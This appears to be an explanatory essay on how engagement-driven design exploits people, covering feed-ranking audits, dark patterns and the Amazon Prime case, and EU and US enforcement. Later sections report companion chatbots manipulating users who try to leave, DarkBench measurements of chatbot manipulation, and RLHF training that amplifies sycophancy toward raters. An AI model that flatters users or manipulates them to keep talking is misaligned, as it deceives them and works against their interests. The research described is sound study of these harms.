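Suppose that $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without otherwise changing it:

| Moreishness, $p$ | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
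| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

Visits become 50% longer while their value to the user falls to zero. A platform that measures only the length of visits would count every step as an improvement until its users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits always gives the user zero net value. They compare the sudden exit to going "cold turkey" and note that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

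Longer visits can also mean better content. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises from 0.9 to 14/15, visits again average 15 items, but now they are worth 7.5 to the user. Someone who sees only the length of visits can't tell this case from the one in which visits are worth nothing.

Some moreishness can be good for users, because gripping content is often more enjoyable. If each item's value rises with moreishness $p$ as $\bar v = 1.5 + 0.4p$, the user does best at $p = 0.5$, where a visit of 11 items is worth 6. A platform that maximizes visit length would raise $p$ to about 0.9, where visits average nearly 19 items and are worth nothing to the user.

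Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and it fails because it misinterprets their behavior. The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self's judgment represents the user's real interest. On that assumption, a feed that gains viewing time from the impulsive self is exploiting the user.

### What Twitter's ranking favored

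Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' own judgments on real feeds. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order.

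The chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects whom each person chose to follow. Earlier research had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people might have chosen to follow angry accounts. An audit that compares the chronological and engagement-ranked feeds for the same person at the same moment can separate that choice from the effect of the ranking.

For each tweet, participants rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. They also answered whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically varied within the chronological feed:

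| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). The researchers got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' content instead.

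Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back. Readers felt a little happier (0.12), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to those in a chronological feed. The ranked feed did modestly worse only on political tweets. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

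The participants were not typical Americans, since 76.7% of them leaned left, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025). When Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed the data with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants, right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility from the ranking. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, had replied to it or retweeted it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the ranking rewarded a provocative style more than a political position.

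### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the participants' answers to test an alternative feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets in that person's pool of about twenty.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, which readers had said they didn't want to see. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

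The result might be different on a real platform. The pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Earlier research on Facebook found the opposite effect for race and religion, where stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. Preferring one's own political side may be more deliberate than other kinds of group loyalty.

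Platforms already use some stated preferences, such as survey answers and "show less" buttons. These are much rarer than clicks, so they are harder to predict, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to favor whatever keeps people on the site. Still, following stated preferences may conflict less with keeping people on the site than this suggests. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to the ranking can make users more likely to stay with a service. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

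### Likes, reposts and replies on X

In a study published three years after the Twitter audit, Epstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' basic values, such as caring for others, tradition, security and achievement. This is a broader standard than whether people want to see a particular post. The researchers collected the feeds in September and October 2024, from a sample chosen to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human ratings labeled which of 19 values each post expressed.

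The researchers then measured which values made a post from an account the user followed more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed. They compared the results with each user's own values using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly reversed and 0 if they are unrelated.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The algorithm favored posts about tradition, following rules and security and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The following table shows how the correlations differed by party and kind of reaction:

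| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the correlation for promoted posts was again about −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch for Democrats is the more reliable finding.

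Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain it. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to argue. If the algorithm weights replies heavily, a Democrat who argues with a post will see more similar posts, argue with those too, and so train the feed further. Epstein called this a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

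The explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, and the analysis of individual reactions covered just 961 reactions from 149 people. If the same share applies there, the correlations for replies rest on about 65 replies. The published weights also date from 2023, more than a year before the researchers collected the feeds. A proper test would randomly vary the weight on replies and check whether the posts in people's feeds changed.

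In the study that Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* covers, people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. A mismatch appeared only in replies, and on average only among Democrats. The article goes further than these results when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable.

### Whether clicks reveal what people want

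Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that people's behavior is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. People who spend an hour on a feed give up other things they could have done with that time, but they can tell a researcher they prefer balanced reporting without giving up anything, and it sounds good. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over stated preferences for this reason. On this view, people who click on angry tweets want angry tweets, and the surveys measure how they would like to see themselves.

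The Twitter audit is evidence against part of this argument. It compared each person's ranked feed with their own chronological feed, so whom they followed can't explain the extra anger in the ranked one. If the ranking had served people's considered wishes, they should have rated its political tweets higher than those in the chronological feed, but they rated them lower. However, the audit can't show that the ratings were more sincere than the clicks. It also covered a single moment, so it can't show that anyone was worse off a month later.

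Epstein's design is weaker against this objection, because someone can value caring highly in life without wanting posts about it, and replying to an offensive post may be a considered act. The study does suggest that some reactions are better evidence of what people want than others. The accounts people follow and the posts they like or repost fit their stated values, so the values questionnaire was measuring something that guides behavior. Replies don't fit those values, yet they get the heavier weight, so a defender of revealed preferences still has to say which behavior reveals what people want.

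In an experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted, then asked people about their experience. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. People who defend ranking by clicks usually accept willingness to pay and to return as evidence, although stated willingness to pay is not the same as paying.

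In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. In the experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people induced to stop using social media were no less happy, and some appeared happier.

Together, these results strongly suggest that clicks are an incomplete guide to what people want, especially for political posts. They do not show that ranked feeds leave people worse off overall. Twitter users slightly preferred their ranked feeds to chronological ones, and a feed can still be worth having even if people somewhat overuse it.

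### What designers chose and what the ranking learned

Some features of a feed can hold people's attention without learning anything about them. Infinite scroll loads more posts when someone reaches the bottom, and autoplay starts the next video automatically. Designers choose these features, which work the same way for everyone. The ranking system, however, learns what each person reacts to. If engineers set it to count replies, for example, it learns which posts provoke them.

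In practice, learned ranking and deliberate design choices are difficult to separate. A feature can itself be the product of learning if a company kept it because it raised engagement in tests. The effect of a feature also depends on the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the harm from autoplay depends on what it plays, just as automatically refilling a guest's bowl does little harm with salad but more with chips. The cause of a change in a feed may also be unclear. In the balanced sample that Efstratiou and colleagues analyzed, Musk's account appeared in 94 of 376 people's chronological feeds but in 179 of their ranked ones. Either strong reactions to Musk's tweets or an engineer's decision to favor his account could explain the difference.

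The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new content puts them in "autopilot mode". This resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg's model. The Commission also argued that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

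Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. The fine could reach 6% of its parent company's worldwide revenue.

In July 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta's Instagram and Facebook. It covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta has to change key features or face a fine that could run into billions of euros (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

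Meta is fighting a related claim in the United States. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the verdict came a day after another in New Mexico that campaigners also welcomed. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, citing designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies appealed in July. Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026) reports that another trial against Meta began in August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion.

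Critics object that such cases blur the line between a product and what it publishes. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. This would get around Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The article also disputes the science behind the addiction claims. The objection about editorial decisions applies more to ranking than to infinite scroll, since choosing which posts to show looks much more like editing than loading the next page does. A verdict that harmful design caused an injury doesn't establish how much of the harm came from the ranking.

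On November 6, 2026, the Commission addressed the ranking in a second case, about TikTok's "For You" feed. The more someone interacts with a kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Officials distinguished this case from those about notifications and endless scrolling. They called it EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Like the earlier findings, these are preliminary, and TikTok can challenge the evidence before any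 final decision.

Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on those that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They were concerned that hundreds of videos in a row about what someone eats in a day could be harmful, even if one is harmless. They also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Designers could still limit the ranking. Martin reports that, according to an internal TikTok review, the company had excluded about 10% of its users, as a control group, from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

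The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. The Twitter audit suggests that this would reduce anger and hostility but might also narrow what people see. Asking about one post at a time could also miss the effects of repetition, because a person might approve of each video in a sequence that harms them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation (2026)* judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing the balance and diversity of perspectives, and the study recommends controls that apply to the whole feed.

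A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Under the rule as described, a platform might comply by adding another signal, such as survey answers, with a very small weight, so the law's effect would depend on how much weight other signals must have.

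## Dark patterns in subscriptions and companion apps

A subscription website deals with most customers only briefly, when they sign up and when they try to leave. It can learn what customers in general tend to do at those two moments, though it can't learn one person's habits over years the way a social media feed can. A dark pattern is a design that uses such tendencies to lead people into choices they would not make if they understood them and could choose easily. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of more than seven per app.

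### The habits behind dark patterns

Most people leave a preselected option as it is, so a checkout page can sell a subscription by selecting it in advance. People also avoid effort, so a company can keep subscribers by adding pages to its cancellation process. Countdown clocks and "last chance" banners rely on people's tendency to decide quickly when an offer seems about to disappear. "Confirmshaming" relies on guilt by making people click on an embarrassing statement to decline, such as "No thanks, I hate saving money".

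At checkout, people who have pressed a large button to continue on several pages in a row come to expect the next large button to do the same.

Accepting defaults and skimming pages usually serves people well, since most defaults are reasonable and nobody has time to read every page. A design exploits these habits when it leaves customers with something they didn't want.

### How A/B testing can find a dark pattern

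In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and compares how many in each group do what it wants, such as sign up. This share is the conversion rate. The company keeps the version with the higher rate and later tests it against another. If $d_t$ is the current design, $d'$ is the new one and $\hat c$ is the measured conversion rate, then

$$d_{t+1} = \begin{cases} d' & \text{if } \hat c(d') > \hat c(d_t) \\ d_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

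This is trial and error with a reward signal, like reinforcement learning, but much slower. People have to think of each new version, and a company that finishes a test every two weeks can improve a page at most 26 times a year.

Suppose 5% of visitors sign up on the current page, all intentionally. A designer shortens the text to make the page tidier, which happens to move the price into the small print. Now 6% sign up, but only 4.8% want the service, and the other 1.2% don't realize they are buying it. With 10,000 visitors in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 500 tests, so the company keeps the new page. Nobody meant to mislead anyone, but the misleading page won because the conversion rate counts both kinds of sign-up equally. If the company had counted only customers who wanted the service, the old page would have won by 5% to 4.8%.

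Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. By that definition, the tidier page becomes a dark pattern only once someone at the company notices how it affects customers, whereas a definition based on the effect itself covers the page from the start.

### How much dark patterns raise sign-ups

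Luguri and Strahilevitz also ran two large randomized experiments on American adults. In the first, participants answered a privacy survey whose questions were decoys, as Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains. The survey ended with an offer of identity-theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee.

The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version marked accepting as the recommended choice. To decline, people had to look under "other options" and then choose an answer about not wanting to protect their data. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not skip right away, and then a confusingly worded final question.

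| Version | Participants who signed up |
|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that aggressive dark patterns provoked a strong backlash but mild ones did not, so mild dark patterns are safer for a company that cares about its reputation. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated participants. In both experiments, once dark patterns were present, the price of the service made no real difference to how many people accepted it.

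The second experiment compared individual tactics. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups. Urgency may still matter for ordinary shopping. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, every dark pattern tested made people more impulsive about a purchase, though the purchases were hypothetical. The privacy survey didn't charge anyone either, and people might be more careful when entering a card number.

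### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States in 2023. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) is the fullest public account, but it presents only one side's allegations.

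Shoppers without Prime saw at least one offer to join, and often several, before they could place an order. One was a full page that they could not avoid. In 2018, its orange button was labeled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper canceled. To refuse, the shopper had to click a less noticeable blue link, "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom. Another version of the checkout preselected a delivery option that included the trial.

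Joining took one or two clicks. Until April 2023, canceling on a computer took at least six, through a process that Amazon called "Iliad", the name of Homer's long epic about the Trojan War:

1. Open the Prime page, the eleventh link in the third column of the account menu.
2. Click "Manage Membership".
3. Click "End Membership", which only opened the first Iliad page.
4. Scroll past a review of Prime's benefits and click "Continue to Cancel", which sat between "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits".
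5. Pass a page of discounts and other payment plans, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. Choose the last of five options, "End Now".

Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, known as Iliad, took at least eight pages and eight clicks on a phone. Customers who clicked on a benefit or a discount were taken out of the process with their subscription still running. Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents obtained by the news site Insider and described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*.

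Some customers who stopped partway must have changed their minds, and a reminder of what they were giving up may have been useful. But Amazon employees found that others left early because they thought they had already canceled. Some of those who failed to cancel used no Prime services in the next 30 days, though the public version of the complaint blacks out how many.

### Optimization or deliberate design

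For enrollment, the complaint describes a process much like the slow learner above. The FTC alleges that Amazon judged the group that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had, and that this group regularly tested new checkout designs. Amazon judged another group, Shopping Design, partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated. The two groups pursued different rewards on the same pages and disagreed about what to do.

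In 2018, a team tested clearer pages on a small share of US customers. It changed the button to read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", shortened the refusal to "No Thanks" and moved the price out of the small print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime group ended the project. In June 2019, Russell Grandinetti, the executive in charge of both groups, told the Prime group to improve the checkout "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon made similar changes for its US customers. Subscriptions fell again, and by December executives had decided to undo the changes because Prime was going to miss its financial goals.

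In each experiment, Amazon kept the version that brought in more subscribers. An internal memorandum from 2020 pointed out that the experiments used the existing checkout as their baseline, so removing misleading elements showed up as a loss of members. It proposed also counting the effect on customers' trust.

If the FTC's account is accurate, Amazon knew that customers were signing up by mistake and kept the misleading pages because of its test results. Its researchers had been studying mistaken sign-ups since 2016. A memorandum for the June 2019 meeting listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a problem, and the executives there read it. They knew from the tests what Amazon would lose by making the pages clearer, and they chose not to accept that loss. The complaint leaves open whether someone wrote the original button labels to mislead people or whether the labels were chosen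 through an earlier test.

The cancellation process, Iliad, looks more like deliberate design. Amazon measured its success by the cancellations it prevented, but barely changed it in the United States between 2016 and 2023, so there is little sign of repeated testing. The FTC alleges that Iliad's main purpose was to thwart people who wanted to cancel. Amazon could evidently have offered a shorter process, since it began simplifying Iliad in the European Union in 2021 under pressure from regulators.

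An Amazon spokesperson told Vice in 2023 that the FTC's claims were false. When the company settled two years later, it maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law" and worked hard to make joining and canceling simple, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*.

### The 2025 settlement

On September 17, 2025, the judge found that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) by collecting billing information before disclosing all of Prime's terms, according to the settlement order in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the two sides still disputed whether canceling was "simple", as the law requires. The jury trial began on September 22, and they settled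 on its fourth day, so no court ruled on Iliad.

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The FTC says $1 billion of this is a penalty and $1.5 billion is for refunds to an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrollment or difficulty canceling. That averages about $43 a person. The total settlement is about a tenth of the $25 billion that, according to the complaint, Amazon collected in Prime fees each year.

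The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, clear disclosure of the price and renewal terms, and an easy way to cancel using the same method the customer used to sign up. These terms will last a decade, according to the National Law Review, and Amazon must also keep detailed records. Amazon can still test which designs get more sign-ups, but the settlement rules out some designs that might do well in those tests.

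### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can exploit some of the same habits in conversation. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, which gives their makers a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye before leaving in 12 to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

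To find out how apps respond, De Freitas and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, it sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
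| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed the user with questions or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if it were physically holding the user back. A friendly host might also say "You're leaving already?", so it is debatable whether replies in the first category are manipulative. Without that category, at least a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

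De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In their main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either one of these replies or, in the control group, a more neutral goodbye, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

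| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

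Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the ordinary goodbye. The most effective one, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, produced more than 14 times as many messages. The absolute effect was small, about 80 extra seconds. Some of it also came from the wording, because people had to write back to hear the "one more thing", while a polite farewell needs no answer. A harmless question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might be a fairer comparison.

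Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not explain any of the results either, perhaps because participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Politeness probably also mattered. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and about 43% of these people answered courteously, even though three-quarters of the 250 repeated that they wanted to leave. This fits the definition of exploitation fairly well, since the chatbot used a social habit to keep people talking after they said they wanted to leave.

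A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship. The experiments didn't test people who had talked to the same companion every night for a year. Such people may be more attached and easier to keep talking, or they may have learned to ignore the tactic. Noticing the manipulation seems to help. According to the HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary of the research, people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

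Replies that sounded needy or controlling made people much more likely to say they would quit (last column of the table), so a company that tracked cancellations would have a reason to drop them. The hint kept people in the conversation longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit. A company that tested replies for longer conversations, and rejected any that drove customers away, would probably keep the hint.

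Nobody has shown that the apps' replies came about this way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies result from optimization, developers' instructions or side effects of training. Chatbots also learn from human writing, which contains many clingy goodbyes, and users write many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai. People were responding to machines that seemed to need them before language models existed. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces the idea back to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet that demanded its owner's attention.

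### Testing chatbots for dark patterns

Kran and colleagues built DarkBench to look for dark patterns in general-purpose language models. They wrote prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behavior, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results, ending with 660. They gave each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three other language models then judged whether each of the 9,240 responses contained the behavior:

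| Behavior | What counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favoring its developer's products | 29% |
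| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which Kran and colleagues suggest may reflect each company's values and policies. Shared training data could also explain the similarity.

DarkBench used prompts written to provoke these behaviors, so its rates don't estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. Some of the categories are also only loosely related to exploitation. A bad summary can change a text's meaning without benefiting anyone, and a model that writes misinformation on request is doing what its user asked. User retention is the category closest to the companion apps' goodbyes, but DarkBench measured only what the models wrote, not whether anyone stayed longer because of it.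 The judges were not entirely neutral either, since the one from Google's Gemini family rated Gemini responses as less biased toward their own brand than the other two judges did.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have replaced them several times since, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. Kran and colleagues tested the models without the private instructions that companies add to their products, and those instructions could make these behaviors more or less common. A chatbot can learn to flatter its users when their ratings help train it, so the low rate for sycophancy should not be reassuring.

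### The law in the United States and the European Union

US federal law has no general ban on dark patterns, but the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also requires sellers of online subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms before collecting billing information, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis.

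To win civil penalties of the kind it sought from Amazon, the FTC has to show that a company knew, or had good reason to know, that its conduct was unlawful. Emails and memoranda about mistaken sign-ups are valuable evidence of such knowledge. If a company's tests had produced the same checkout page and nobody had looked into why it worked, the FTC could still have ordered changes, but a penalty would have been harder to win.

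The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their ability to make free and informed choices. The ban excludes practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection laws, so a misleading subscription page mostly falls under the older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract during the withdrawal period, usually 14 days.

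The EU's AI Act is the law most relevant to companion apps. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect, so a company might not escape it by showing that it didn't intend to change users' behavior. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Eighty extra seconds of conversation would be very unlikely to qualify, but a regulator might have a case if a chatbot kept a lonely teenager up night after night.

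## The GPT-4o update that learned to flatter

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw it because ChatGPT had started agreeing with users and praising them far too readily. Nobody has shown how companion apps came to give clingy replies when users say goodbye, but OpenAI published an account of what it had changed in GPT-4o. One change was to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

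Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". Agreeing with users is not wrong in itself, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

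### How people's ratings train a chatbot

A language model starts out as a base model, which predicts how a text continues. Developers usually then train it to imitate example conversations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the next step relies on people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and its training adjusts the scores until

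$$P(\text{people prefer } y \text{ to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people pick one answer over another 60% of the time, its score should be about 0.4 higher. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The chatbot is the learner here, and the people who rate it are the target. During training, the reward model stands in for these raters, just as a simulated person stood in for the real participants in the laboratory experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues.

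Now suppose that a user states a false belief and raters tend to prefer an answer that agrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with that tendency. If training found the exact optimum, the chatbot's new policy would be

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its policy before this step and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Take an invented chatbot that initially agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time. If all agreeing answers score the same, and all corrections do too, its rate of agreement after training is:

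| How often raters pick the agreeing answer | Weak push ($\beta=1$) | Stronger push ($\beta=5$) | Very strong push ($\beta=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

If raters prefer answers that agree with a user's error 60 to 40, training can make the chatbot agree almost every time, just as the best response to someone who plays rock half the time is to play paper every time. Training favors honesty if raters lean the other way. It also has little agreement to amplify if the model has already learned the fact well and almost never agrees with the error.

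Answers vary in how well they score, and strong training favors the highest-scoring ones. A few agreeable answers that score unusually well can therefore increase sycophancy, even if answers that correct the user score higher on average.

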